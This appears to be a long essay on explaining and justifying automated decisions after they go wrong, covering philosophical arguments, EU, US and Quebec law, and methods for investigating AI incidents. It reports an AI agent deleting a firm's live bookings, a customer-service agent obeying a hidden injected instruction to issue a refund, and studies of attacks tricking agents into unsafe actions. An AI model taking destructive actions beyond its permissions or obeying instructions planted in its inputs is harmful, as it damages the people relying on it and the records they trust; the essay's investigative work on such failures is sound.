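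Philosophers disagree about whether public reason requires explainable AI. Jocelyn Maclure argues that organisations should have a legal duty to show that they can explain and justify automated decisions that affect people's wellbeing, rights and opportunities. People make important decisions within institutions, such as courts, that demand reasons and allow review, so the opacity of human minds does not excuse opaque AI.

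Da Silva (2023), in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, replies that this argument supports good institutions, not explainable AI. Doctors have long prescribed lithium without knowing exactly how it works. Public reason requires a good case for permitting a treatment and opportunities for review and appeal, and regulators can provide all of these for an opaque AI tool. They can demand clinical trials, check safety, and audit the tool after it goes on sale.

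Da Silva's reply is convincing on whether to allow a medical tool, but it is harder to extend to someone whose benefits have stopped. A claimant can't refuse the fraud model, whereas a patient who is told that nobody fully understands a treatment can turn it down. Reviewers and appeal panels also need information about the particular case. "We approved this system after rigorous testing" is equally true for every claimant, so it doesn't help a panel decide whether the agency treated one of them correctly.

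### Whether people can trust a system that nobody can explain

Babic, Cohen and Savulescu argue in *Justifiability and AI* (2026) that people can trust a model without an explanation as long as it is reliable and justifiable. People trust paracetamol because of the institutions that test and approve it, although scientists still don't fully understand how it relieves pain. Understanding can even reduce trust, as it would if a transparent and otherwise fair system for allocating organs penalised patients who drive red sports cars.

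They therefore argue for a right to justification instead of a right to explanation. In their main example, a system ranks a patient named Tom low in the queue for a kidney. A list of the inputs that mattered would not tell him whether his place is defensible, which depends on factors such as how much he needs the kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed, and whether race played a part. In an extreme version, 50 older white patients in poor health fill the first 50 places, and 50 younger, healthy Black patients fill the rest. Tom, who is Black, is number 57, and he can make a strong complaint without looking inside the model.

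Babic and colleagues compare this to an appeal, where the judge asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound, not what actually led her to her decision. But the trial judge gave her own reasons for deciding that case, whereas a model has usually given none, so someone has to write them afterwards. Babic and colleagues also accept that evidence of a bribe would be relevant to an appeal. An incident resembles the bribe in one respect, because there is already evidence that something went wrong in how the decision was made.

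Suppose the queue is fair overall and Tom's place, number 57, looks reasonable. Then a nurse discovers that somebody recorded the wrong blood group for him, and that with the right one he would be twelfth. The justification for the queue is as good as before, but Tom has lost 45 places through a mistake. Only an account of what put him at number 57 would reveal that mistake.

Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, argues that reliability is not enough even for someone who cares only about outcomes. In high-stakes work, a person usually makes the final decision using the system's output, and people often use that output badly. Buijsman cites an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Those working alone were right 55.5% of the time. Those helped by an AI system that was 86% accurate were right only 53.9%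 of the time, largely because they kept their own answer in 72% of the cases where they disagreed with it. In another study, of 181 professional recruiters, those with a more accurate system did worse than those with a less accurate one because they put in less effort. Quoting a model's accuracy therefore doesn't show how good the operator's decisions are.

Outcomes also depend on how well an organisation corrects its mistakes. Someone who accepts the facts but disputes the reasoning needs to know what the reasoning was. Buijsman concedes that current explanation methods seldom help people use AI systems better, and that the argument from outcomes would fail if an opaque system produced better results. The argument from procedure would still hold, because people have an interest in being able to contest how an institution treats them even if the results stay the same.

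Buijsman concludes that operators must be able to explain their decisions, which doesn't always mean explaining the AI. At one health insurer, a system pays the claims that score highly enough and passes the others to employees, who assess them without its help. Anyone whose claim fails can get reasons from the person who rejected it. This is a sensible design, but it has to be in place before anything goes wrong, because if the system stopped a payment by itself, there is no such person to ask.

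### What changes when the decision was wrong

Most of these arguments are about whether people should accept a system's decisions in general. After an incident, everyone may already agree that the decision was wrong. If the claimant was entitled to her money, the agency can't show that stopping it was right, but it can still try to defend its choice to use the system, its reliance on the output in her case, and its safeguards against error.

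A wrong decision can arguably still be justified if it came from a good procedure. Buijsman traces this idea to John Rawls, for whom an imperfect procedure is just if it reaches the right result often enough, and its individual decisions are justified if officials apply it consistently. For example, a fair trial can convict an innocent person, and officials may act on the verdict because the trial was fair. But once somebody shows that the verdict was mistaken, the court should quash the conviction, and it would be absurd to tell the prisoner that the verdict had been correct.

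Austin's distinction between justifications and excuses helps clarify what the agency can say. Suppose the claimant had told the agency that she was moving, and a note on her file said so, but a caseworker confirmed the hold without reading it. The agency may be able to justify using the model if the model wrongly stops fewer payments than the alternatives. It can't justify relying on the score in this case, because the note was on her file. The caseworker may have an excuse if she had to review 320 flagged claims in an eight-hour day, which left 90 seconds for each. But the agency set her workload, so that excuse would count against the agency's safeguards.

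How good an excuse has to be depends on what is at stake. In *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), Austin says a person can plead inadvertence for treading on a snail, but not for treading on a baby. "We didn't foresee this kind of error" might excuse a shop whose system recommends the wrong shoes. It is a much weaker excuse for an agency whose error can leave someone unable to pay her rent, especially if more testing would have revealed the problem.

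Some of the people responsible for an unjustified decision may have an excuse, and so not be blameworthy. Babic and colleagues overlook this when they write that those responsible are blameworthy. The agency has to pay the claimant whether or not anyone is to blame.

The agency might also say that it only paused the payment to check it. A pause can be acceptable even if the claimant turns out to be honest, just as searching an innocent traveller's luggage can be. The agency then has to justify the length of the pause and the hardship it caused. The same evidence might justify a delay of three days but not one of two months.

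### Fifty wrongful stops or twenty

Suppose an agency's staff would wrongly stop 50 payments in 10,000 claims, and its new system wrongly stops 20. The system reduces a claimant's chance of wrongly losing a payment from 1 in 200 to 1 in 500. If everything else is equal, this is a strong justification for using the system, and the agency could have given it in advance to every claimant, including the 20 whose payments were wrongly stopped.

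Other things may not be equal. A system that never stopped a payment would make no wrongful stops at all, so the agency also has to show that the new one catches about as much fraud as staff did. It should check how long the errors last and who suffers them, too. In this invented example, both get worse:

| | Staff | System |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful stops in 10,000 claims | 50 | 20 |
| Days to correct each one | 4 | 30 |
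| Total days of delay | 200 | 600 |
| Wrongful stops among 1,000 recent migrants | 5 | 16 |
| Wrongful stops among the other 9,000 claimants | 45 | 4 |

The system makes fewer errors but causes three times as much delay, perhaps because nobody can work out what went wrong. Wrongful stops have fallen from 50 to 20, but the risk for recent migrants has more than tripled, from 0.5% to 1.6%, while the risk for everyone else has fallen from 0.5% to about 0.04%. An agency that reported only the fall in the total would hide a serious injustice, even though its figures were accurate.

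Suppose instead that the system really is better in every respect. The 20 people who lose their payments under the system are still not just a subset of the 50 who would have lost them under staff, because a system and a caseworker make different mistakes. If 5 of the 20 would have lost their payments either way, the change has spared 45 people and harmed 15 who would otherwise have been fine. All 15 had a lower risk beforehand, but it would be false to tell them that they ended up better off.

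The error rate also applies equally to all 10,000 claimants, so it can't explain why the agency stopped one woman's payment and not her neighbour's, and it doesn't justify stopping hers. The agency owes each of the 20 an admission that the decision was wrong, the money it withheld, compensation for losses such as late-payment charges, and an account of what happened in that person's case. It should also fix whatever would cause the same error again. The agency and the other claimants benefit from the system, so it would be unfair to leave the 20 to bear the losses from its mistakes.

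The lower error rate even makes this duty easier to meet, because the agency has 20 cases to investigate instead of 50, although each may take longer.

### Who has to answer

On Binns's definition, whoever gives the justification must be able to face a sanction, which rules out the model. The justification could come from the developer, who may know most about how the model works; the caseworker, who may have seen the file; or the agency's managers, who chose the threshold. The claimant most needs it to come from whoever can release her money, correct her record and change the rule, which will usually be the operator. The operator may need facts from the developer, but it should get them itself rather than send her to a software company that can't pay her.

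Before Indiana automated its welfare decisions, people who received a "failure to cooperate" notice could call a caseworker, who could tell them which document or signature was missing. Afterwards they had nobody to call, according to a state senator whom Vredenburgh quotes. A helpline would not be enough if its staff could only read out what was on the screen. Different people may investigate the decision and write to the claimant, but somebody with authority has to take responsibility for the answer.

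Sometimes there is a chain of operators. In the PocketOS case, PocketOS's AI agent deleted a car rental firm's bookings. That may well excuse the rental firm, but it still had to answer to the renter at the counter, because it was the one that could find her a car. PocketOS had to answer to the rental firm for giving the agent access to live data.

This also makes responsibility gaps less important. Even if nobody deserves blame, somebody still has the power to correct the mistake, and the person harmed can fairly expect an answer from them.

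### Six tests for an explanation

These arguments support six tests. They are moral standards, and the law may require more or less.

1. It is true. Vredenburgh points out that a false explanation is useless or harmful to people who act on it. An account of the cause must be faithful, and the agency's reason for a rule must be one it actually had. Babic and colleagues would reject part of this test, because they allow people to compose a justification afterwards, which would let an operator choose whichever respectable reason happened to fit.

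2. It concerns this case. Buijsman argues that general information about a system lets people challenge the system but not an individual decision. "We wrongly stop only 0.2% of payments" fails this test. Vredenburgh thinks that the general rules are usually enough, and Taylor would look at outcomes across many cases.

3. It names the rule or value that the operator relied on. Binns and Vredenburgh both support this, since without it the claimant can't tell whether to dispute the facts or the policy. "We hold claims above 70 because we can't check every claim" passes, though she may think it a bad policy. Those who believe that a reliable process is justification enough would see little need for this test.

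4. The person harmed can understand it. Taylor argues that an explanation which only an ideal expert could follow does nothing for actual people. Vredenburgh would let a free adviser do some of the work, which seems reasonable. Da Silva would object if she had to understand how the model works. She doesn't, but she does have to understand what happened to her and why the operator thought it was entitled to act that way.

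5. She can challenge it. As Vredenburgh says, an explanation of a refused benefit can't overturn the refusal unless there is an appeals process, and an appeals process is little use to people who don't know whether to appeal. Da Silva also wants review and appeal. The main objection is to the cost of preparing explanations that people could use in this way. Karlan and Kugelberg argue that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, according to MINT Research's summary of their 2025 paper. That is a better argument against explaining every decision than against explaining the ones that went wrong.

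6. It comes from someone with the authority to answer and put things right. This follows from Binns's definition of accountability, and Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, similarly wants people to be able to learn the reason, complain, get a correction and, if necessary, receive compensation. An operator might reject this test on the grounds that the fault was the developer's. But even if that is true, the operator is still the one holding the claimant's money.

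## What the law entitles an affected person to know

Several laws give affected people a right to be told how a decision was made. These rights are narrower than the moral grounds for an explanation, because most of them apply only to decisions about a particular person. A claimant whose payment was stopped by a fraud model can often use them, but a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car usually can't.

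### Decisions a computer makes alone

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the decision. A benefits agency would normally rely on a law, which must contain its own safeguards.

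Article 15(1)(h) also gives anyone subject to such a decision the right to obtain, on request, "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the significance and likely consequences of the processing. The controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, is usually the operator. It must reply in plain language, normally within a month and free of charge.

The word "explanation" appears only in the GDPR's preamble, which isn't binding on its own, so scholars argued for years over whether people had a right to one. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, has since answered much of that question in two cases about credit scores.

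A bank in Germany refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Under a narrower ruling, the applicant would have had nobody to ask, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA would have said that it had decided nothing. Having an employee approve every score therefore may not exempt an operator from Article 22 of the GDPR. But the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out that the judgment did not settle how much the applicant was entitled to know.

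### The €10 phone contract

The second case, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), began when a mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting". It refused to explain further, saying the rest was a trade secret.

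Besides being vague, the information CK received, including a score, indicated that her credit was very good, yet the assessment behind the refusal had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. The Viennese court handling the case suspected that the explanation was untrue. It appointed an expert, who wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the data it had used, the formula, the value it had given CK on each factor and the ranges within which people receive the same value. So that CK could check this information, the expert also wanted a list of scores that the same calculation had produced in the six months before and after hers.

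The CJEU set a different standard, holding that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. They must be able to understand which of their personal data the controller used and, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible. A system's complexity does not excuse the controller from explaining it.

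The court suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, for example, "With an income €200 a month higher, you would have got the contract." This is called a counterfactual explanation. It is the only type that the court singled out as potentially sufficient, and national courts still have to decide whether it is enough in a given case.

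The words "actually applied" matter most after an incident because they rule out an explanation that is clear and plausible but wrong. The court held that if Dun & Bradstreet had in fact obtained two different results for CK, it had to explain the difference. The ruling helps her less in detecting a false explanation, because the court did not adopt the expert's list. She can demand her own data and check them for mistakes, but she will often need a regulator or a judge to find out whether the explanation of the calculation is true.

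A controller can't refuse to explain a decision simply by claiming that the explanation would reveal a trade secret. Austrian law had generally denied people access in such cases, but the CJEU held that the GDPR does not permit such a rule. A controller that believes an explanation would expose its trade secrets, or other people's data, must give the information to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the person may see.

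Governments have more freedom than companies to restrict these rights. Article 23 lets them do so by legislation, for purposes that include protecting social security, provided that the restriction is necessary and proportionate and leaves the essence of the right intact. A benefits agency may therefore be able to withhold details that would help people cheat, but only if a law allows it.

### Decisions a person makes with a computer's help

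Many operators have an employee make the final decision, and the GDPR's right becomes uncertain once that employee does more than approve a score. Article 86 of the AI Act covers some of these cases. It applies when an operator bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes systems for hiring, education, policing and access to essential services. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must believe that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

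This would suit April, the job applicant whom Herbert rejected on a system's advice, because it covers both the system's recommendation and how Herbert interpreted it.

Article 86 has three exceptions. It does not cover the systems in point 2 of Annex III, which according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* are safety components in road traffic, utilities and digital infrastructure. Other laws can restrict it. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so Górski (2026) concludes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* that it does not cover credit scoring, which has its own rule.

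It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Most of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union amended it to postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set requirements for them. For Annex III systems, these rules now start on 2 December 2027. The amendment did not postpone Article 86, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm briefing, explains that the provisions that were not postponed began to apply in August 2026.

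The right to an explanation in Article 86 is formally in force, but the rule that classifies systems as "high-risk" has been postponed. A claimant could argue that the right already applies because Annex III lists the agency's system. The agency could reply that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rule applies. The agency probably has the better argument, because the postponed rules also exempt some listed systems that pose little risk, and until those rules apply, nobody can say for certain which systems the right covers.

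Older systems may stay outside the Act for longer. Under the amended text, the Act applies to operators of a high-risk system that was in use before the new start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Public authorities' systems must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A benefits agency that began using its fraud model in 2025 and leaves it unchanged may be able to refuse requests under Article 86 until then. The GDPR has no such exemption for older systems, so a claimant is better off citing it first if the decision was automated.

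Borrowers have a clearer right. Under Article 18(8) of the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from November 2026, a consumer can ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of how it assessed her creditworthiness. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, as well as its significance and effects on the decision. She can also give her own view and ask the lender to review the result. As Górski notes, the right applies whenever the assessment involved automated processing, so a lender can't avoid the duty by having a person sign the refusal.

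### Refused credit in the United States, and a rule from Quebec

American law gives people no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but its strict rule about credit long predates modern AI. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down an application must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender generally has 30 days to notify her. It can't just cite its internal policies or write that she failed to reach the required score.

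The official commentary on Regulation B requires a lender's stated reasons to accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason, the letter must say so, even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor hurt her. It may write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. An applicant therefore learns which factors to dispute, but often not what rule the lender applied or whether that rule was justified.

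In circulars issued in 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, said that lenders get no exemption for using complex algorithms. Under the circulars, a lender that can't identify the specific reasons for a model's refusals can't lawfully rely on that model, and it may not choose the closest reason on a standard form if the real one isn't listed. The CFPB can easily withdraw such guidance, and it withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice in May 2025. An applicant can more safely cite the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which bind lenders even if the CFPB withdraws its circulars.

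Quebec requires more than either the American credit rule or the text of the GDPR. Since September 2023, a business there that uses only automated processing to make a decision about someone must tell her so by the time it announces the decision. If she asks, it must also tell her which personal information it used and "the reasons and the principal factors and parameters" that led to the decision. She can have the information corrected and present her case to an employee who is in a position to review the decision. The rule covers every such decision, whereas the GDPR covers only those with significant effects. It also lists reasons separately from factors, which suggests that a list of influential inputs is not enough.

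### Whether a legal explanation has to justify the decision

The terms "logic", "reasons" and "main elements" in this legislation could each refer to a mechanism or a justification. On the narrowest reading, a company only has to describe how its system works in general. Górski reports that an Amsterdam appeal court required disclosure of only the overall weights in a model, and that Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar position. Courts have also tended to hold that people are not entitled to enough information to recalculate their own scores.

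Overall weights can mislead the person who asked. In Górski's example, income accounts for half the weight in a credit model across all applicants, but one applicant was refused a loan because of her credit history. If she learns only the overall weights, she may spend months trying to raise her income. The narrowest reading is hard to defend after *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which requires an explanation of both the result and the procedure.

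Górski wants the law to go well beyond that, arguing that explanation software was built for engineers and its output means little to anyone else. In research Górski cites, lawyers were unsure what to make of text in which software had highlighted the most influential passages. A lender that sends such material to a customer formally complies with the law but tells her nothing she can use, which Górski calls a "regulatory fiction".

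The alternative borrows from the philosophy of science the distinction between how someone reaches a conclusion and how she defends it to others. Górski thinks affected people need the defence. It should set out the facts of the case and the relevant law and contract terms, and connect them in an argument that the customer and a regulator can follow. A Polish judge may consult an expert and nearly always follows the expert's opinion, but can't simply write in the judgment that an expert decided the matter. By the same standard, a bank shouldn't be able to justify its decision just by saying that a scoring agency gave the applicant a low score.

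The proposal has some support in existing texts. The Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to explain the significance and effects of the processing as well as its logic. European regulators' guidelines on the GDPR recommend telling people why the controller considers each category of data relevant. Górski reports that Berlin's data protection authority was the first to require a justification for an automated decision. In many countries, administrative law separately requires public agencies to state the grounds for their decisions.

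A duty to justify decisions would expose problems that a technical explanation does not. Suppose a lender's software reports that being 55 contributed 40% towards a refusal. This may be accurate, and the lender could send it to the applicant without further thought. If the lender also had to state a legal basis for counting her age against her, it might discover that it had none.

But Górski's proposal has the same weakness as the right to justification that Babic and colleagues favour, since the operator could write its defence afterwards. Górski suggests that language models could draft these documents from the case file and the output of explanation software, and concedes that such models sometimes state falsehoods as fact. A lender that had made a mistake could use a tool that argues convincingly for any refusal to defend it. The CJEU's standard guards against this, because a defence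 that played no part in the decision does not describe what the controller "actually applied". The sensible course is to require a faithful account of the decision first and then, unless the decision was wrong, the argument that it was lawful.

Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023), in *Lost in Translation*, doubt that explanation software can serve the purposes for which the law requires reasons. They argue that someone who has to defend a decision tends to take more care over it. Giving reasons also treats the affected person as someone who is owed an answer, and allows her to contest the outcome. It strengthens the institution's authority too, by making the institution more accountable and its decisions easier to accept and follow.

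Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that explanations generated by software provide almost none of these benefits. Having a second program describe a model's output afterward doesn't improve the model's decisions. Giving someone an automatically generated chart probably doesn't show them respect. An expert can use the chart as a clue to what went wrong, but a layperson can't base an appeal on it. Such explanations are good at making people trust the system, which the researchers consider dangerous when the other benefits are missing.

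Jurors decide whether people go to prison, but the law often excuses them from giving reasons or even forbids it. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues think the law can accept this because having to deliberate together and reach agreement also constrains jurors. They infer that the main purpose of making officials give reasons is to restrain human judgement, and that a model has no such judgement to restrain.

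They also point out that the organisation writing the explanation is often the reader's opponent, and that it can choose among several true explanations. Suppose a lender requires a score of 60 and an applicant gets 57. An extra €150 of monthly income would have added 4 points, closing a credit card would have added 3, and living in the next postcode would have added 5. Any one of these changes would have got her the loan. If the lender mentions only her income, it has given her a true counterfactual explanation of the type that the CJEU said could be sufficient, but she will never learn that a different postcode would have added the most points. A court that accepts counterfactuals should therefore ask which others the lender found and left out.

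This is a strong argument against forwarding a program's output to the person affected, but a weaker one against the legal duty to explain, which falls on an organisation. If a manager at the benefits agency must sign the answer and may have to defend it before a judge, she has the same incentive to be careful as any other official, and she may examine the model more closely before using it again. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues accept that explanations might influence the people around a system in this way, but want evidence that this happens.

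### When there was an accident and no decision about anyone

A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car has as much reason to ask why as the claimant or the borrower, but neither Article 22 of the GDPR nor Article 86 of the AI Act covers her case. Article 22 applies to decisions such as refusing someone credit, and the car made no decision of that kind about her. Article 86 applies to decisions that an operator makes using a system on the Annex III list, and it excludes road traffic safety components. She may be able to use her general right of access to get camera footage in which she is identifiable, but the footage would show what happened without explaining why the car hit her.

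The renter whose booking disappeared with PocketOS's database is in a similar position, because the agent that deleted the database made no decision about that renter.

Laws about incidents mostly require companies to report to authorities. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system must investigate serious incidents and report them to the national regulator, but has no duty to tell the victim what it found. These reports are still some way off because they depend on the high-risk rules, which have been postponed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* noted in the summer of 2026 that the European Commission had still not published its final guidance on incident reporting.

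The EU's new Product Liability Directive will soon give injured people a better way to obtain evidence through the courts. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate and must protect trade secrets, and the court can require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form. If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court will presume that the product was defective unless the defendant proves otherwise. A claimant can also get help with proving the defect or its link to the injury if the technology's complexity makes this excessively difficult.

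This disclosure rule could help the pedestrian more than a right to an explanation would, because a manufacturer that doesn't disclose evidence is likely to lose. But she has to sue first, and she receives only evidence, which her lawyer and an expert must turn into an account of what happened. If the car was on the market before the cut-off date, the older directive applies, which has no such rule.

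The new directive also covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data not used professionally. A family whose photographs an AI agent deleted might have a claim, but PocketOS would not, because it is a company and used its data for business. A claimant who only lost money when her benefits stopped would not have a claim either. Claims are also mainly against manufacturers. The European Commission proposed a second directive to help people get evidence from the operators of high-risk systems, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

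The United States relies on a patchwork of general laws. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, report that no broad federal rule requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour by their models if it has not yet caused concrete harm. The disclosure duties that exist usually serve someone other than the person affected. Listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. A new Californian law requires AI companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, such as losing control of their technology. Since 2021, the federal road safety regulator has required companies to send it reports of certain crashes involving automated vehicles.

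The main exception concerns personal data. All 50 US states require companies to notify people when a security breach exposes certain types of information about them. An agent that deletes customers' records without revealing them to anyone may not trigger these laws. The GDPR is broader, because its definition of a breach includes accidental destruction and loss. If an agent deleted European customers' records through a security failure and the risk to those customers was high, the controller would have to tell them directly, in plain language, what had happened, the likely consequences and what it was doing about them. It would not have to explain why the agent deleted the records.

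An American who has suffered harm can still sue, and each side in a lawsuit can demand relevant documents from the other, although the developer may have much of the technical evidence. Winning doesn't guarantee an explanation. When Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger named Moffatt wrong information about fares, a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay without learning how the chatbot had produced it.

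| Situation | Right or duty | What the explanation or disclosure must contain | Who tells whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer alone makes a decision with significant effects (EU) | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The procedure and principles actually applied, including which personal data the controller used and how | The controller tells the person, on request |
| A lender assesses someone's credit partly by automated means (EU) | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The logic and risks of the processing, and its significance and effects on the decision | The lender tells the applicant, on request |
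| An operator decides using a listed high-risk system (EU) | AI Act, Article 86, probably not usable before December 2027 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The operator tells the affected person, on request |
| A lender refuses credit (US) | Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | The specific principal reasons, which must be the real ones | The lender tells the applicant, either automatically or on request |
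| A computer alone makes a decision of any kind (Quebec) | Private-sector privacy law | The information used, the reasons, and the principal factors and parameters | The business tells the person, on request |
| A defective AI product injures someone (EU) | Product Liability Directive, for products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Relevant evidence, within limits that the court sets | The defendant discloses it to the claimant during a lawsuit |
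| A high-risk system causes a serious incident (EU) | AI Act, Article 73, dependent on the postponed high-risk rules | A report of the incident | The developer tells the regulator |
| A security failure destroys or exposes personal data (EU) | GDPR rules on data breaches | What happened, the likely consequences and the remedy | The controller tells the regulator, and the people affected if the risk to them is high |
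| A security breach exposes personal data (US) | State breach notification laws | Notice of the breach, with details that vary by state | The company tells the people affected, and sometimes a regulator |
| A cybersecurity incident is material to investors (US) | Securities and Exchange Commission rules | Its nature, scope, timing and likely impact on the company | The listed company tells the public |

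## Finding out what happened before explaining it

An organisation can't describe the procedure it "actually applied" to someone, as the CJEU requires, unless somebody kept a record of it. Suppose a car rental firm uses an AI agent to tidy up its bookings, and the agent deletes a customer's reservation. She arrives to find no car and asks why. Any explanation the manager wrote that afternoon would be a guess. The firm first has to save the evidence, put the events in order and rerun the case before it can work out what caused the deletion.

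### Why the operator often lacks the evidence

The rental firm owes the customer an explanation but may have little information to base it on. As Piernot points out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, an AI-assisted decision usually depends on a chain of models, data sources, software services, business rules and people, and different organisations control different parts. The rental firm has its customer files. The company that sold it the agent may have the agent's instructions and settings, a developer has the model, and a cloud supplier may have the only log of what the agent did.

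According to Piernot, companies that connect an AI service to their own software often log the inputs and outputs but not the model version, prompt, retrieved documents or thresholds that shaped the result. Suppliers also update and replace their models, so a system tested in spring may behave differently in autumn. Without version records, the firm may never learn which configuration deleted the booking.

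This can happen even if everyone is honest, though a supplier that expects a lawsuit has a reason to be slow. The firm's best protection is a contract that requires each supplier to keep certain records and hand them over after an incident. If it doesn't have one, it should ask for the records on the first day.

### What to save

| What to save | Why an investigator needs it | Who usually has it |
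|---|---|---|
| The exact model version | A newer version may behave differently | The developer |
| The agent's instructions and settings, including its permissions | They determine what it was trying to do and what it could do | The operator or the company that sold it the agent |
| Everything the agent read, including retrieved documents | One of these may have set off the harmful action | The operator, sometimes only in part |
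| The agent's written reasoning and commands, with times | They give the order of events | The agent's supplier or the developer |
| The files as they stood before the action | A replay has to start from them | The operator or its cloud supplier |
| What staff approved, changed or ignored | People are often part of the cause | The operator |

Aircraft carry flight recorders so that investigators can find out what happened in an accident. Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should have an equivalent, which they called an "ethical black box". The version described in *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) continuously records the robot's sensor data, motor commands, internal status and the high-level decisions of its AI. It records the date and time of each entry and is tough enough to survive an accident. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) adds the behaviour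 of the system's users, so a self-driving car's box would also record what the driver did.

Recording decisions separately from sensor data helps an investigator tell similar failures apart. If a care robot drives past a man lying on the floor, its cameras may have missed him, or its software may have detected him and ranked another task higher. His family would hear a different explanation in each case, and the manufacturer would have to fix a different part.

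A black box recorder has limited memory and overwrites its oldest records. According to *Robot Accident Investigation*, a flight recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of data, while a car's may keep as little as 30 seconds. Many software services also delete logs on a schedule, so after an incident the operator should first switch off automatic deletion. Designers still have to decide what to record, how often and for how long, and how to protect the privacy of people who appear in the data. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) left these questions for further research, and *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) has since proposed a draft open standard for one type of robot.

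### Putting the events in order

The timeline should begin well before the harmful action, with the last software update, the last change to the agent's permissions and any earlier complaints. It should continue until somebody noticed the harm, stopped the agent and told the customer. Records from different companies may use different time zones, which can make an effect seem to come before its cause.

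Writing down what should have happened at each point also helps. The US Army developed the after-action review, a debriefing in which a team goes through what was meant to happen, what did happen and why. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI’s Faults with AAR/AI*, adapted it for AI and tested it on people who knew strategy games. All of them looked for faults in an AI player and could see a full explanation of its reasoning, but only some followed the review steps. Those who did were, on average, almost six times as likely to find any particular fault. A game is much simpler than an incident involving several companies, but the result suggests that an explanation of a system's reasoning is far more useful to people who have a procedure for going through it.

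The step at fault may come earlier in the timeline than the last step before the harm, which people are tempted to blame. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) describes a customer service agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it and issues the refund. The refund command only carries out the decision made in the step before. Language models that read such records to find the faulty step are usually wrong. Shah reports that the best of them picked the right step only about 14% of the time on one benchmark.

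Reading many records at once can also mislead. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, examined 24,000 test runs in which somebody had tried to trick an agent into unsafe behaviour. In 84.9% of the successful attacks they could classify, the harmful content had reached the agent in a response from an online service. But 84.6% of the test cases they could classify delivered the content that way, so the first figure is not evidence that such responses are especially dangerous.

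### Running the case again

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that nobody should claim that something in an agent's history caused it to act without first testing the claim in an experiment. The investigator restores the situation just before the event, changes only the suspected cause, and lets the agent continue. *ReplayRCA* (2026) uses the same idea to score diagnoses of failed tasks. It resets the environment to the step identified in the diagnosis, substitutes a different action there, and counts how often the agent then completes the task correctly.

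The rental firm should replay the incident in a sealed copy of its system, so that the agent can't delete more real bookings. Anything the agent reached over the internet is harder to reproduce, because a live service may give a different answer now. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating what AI models do, suggests having a language model simulate the missing replies. That may be the only option, but the firm would then have to admit that part of the replay was invented.

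A single replay proves little, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. Shah notes that the outputs of models running on a supplier's shared computers vary even at the setting meant to remove this randomness. So the firm has to run each version many times and compare how often the harm occurs.

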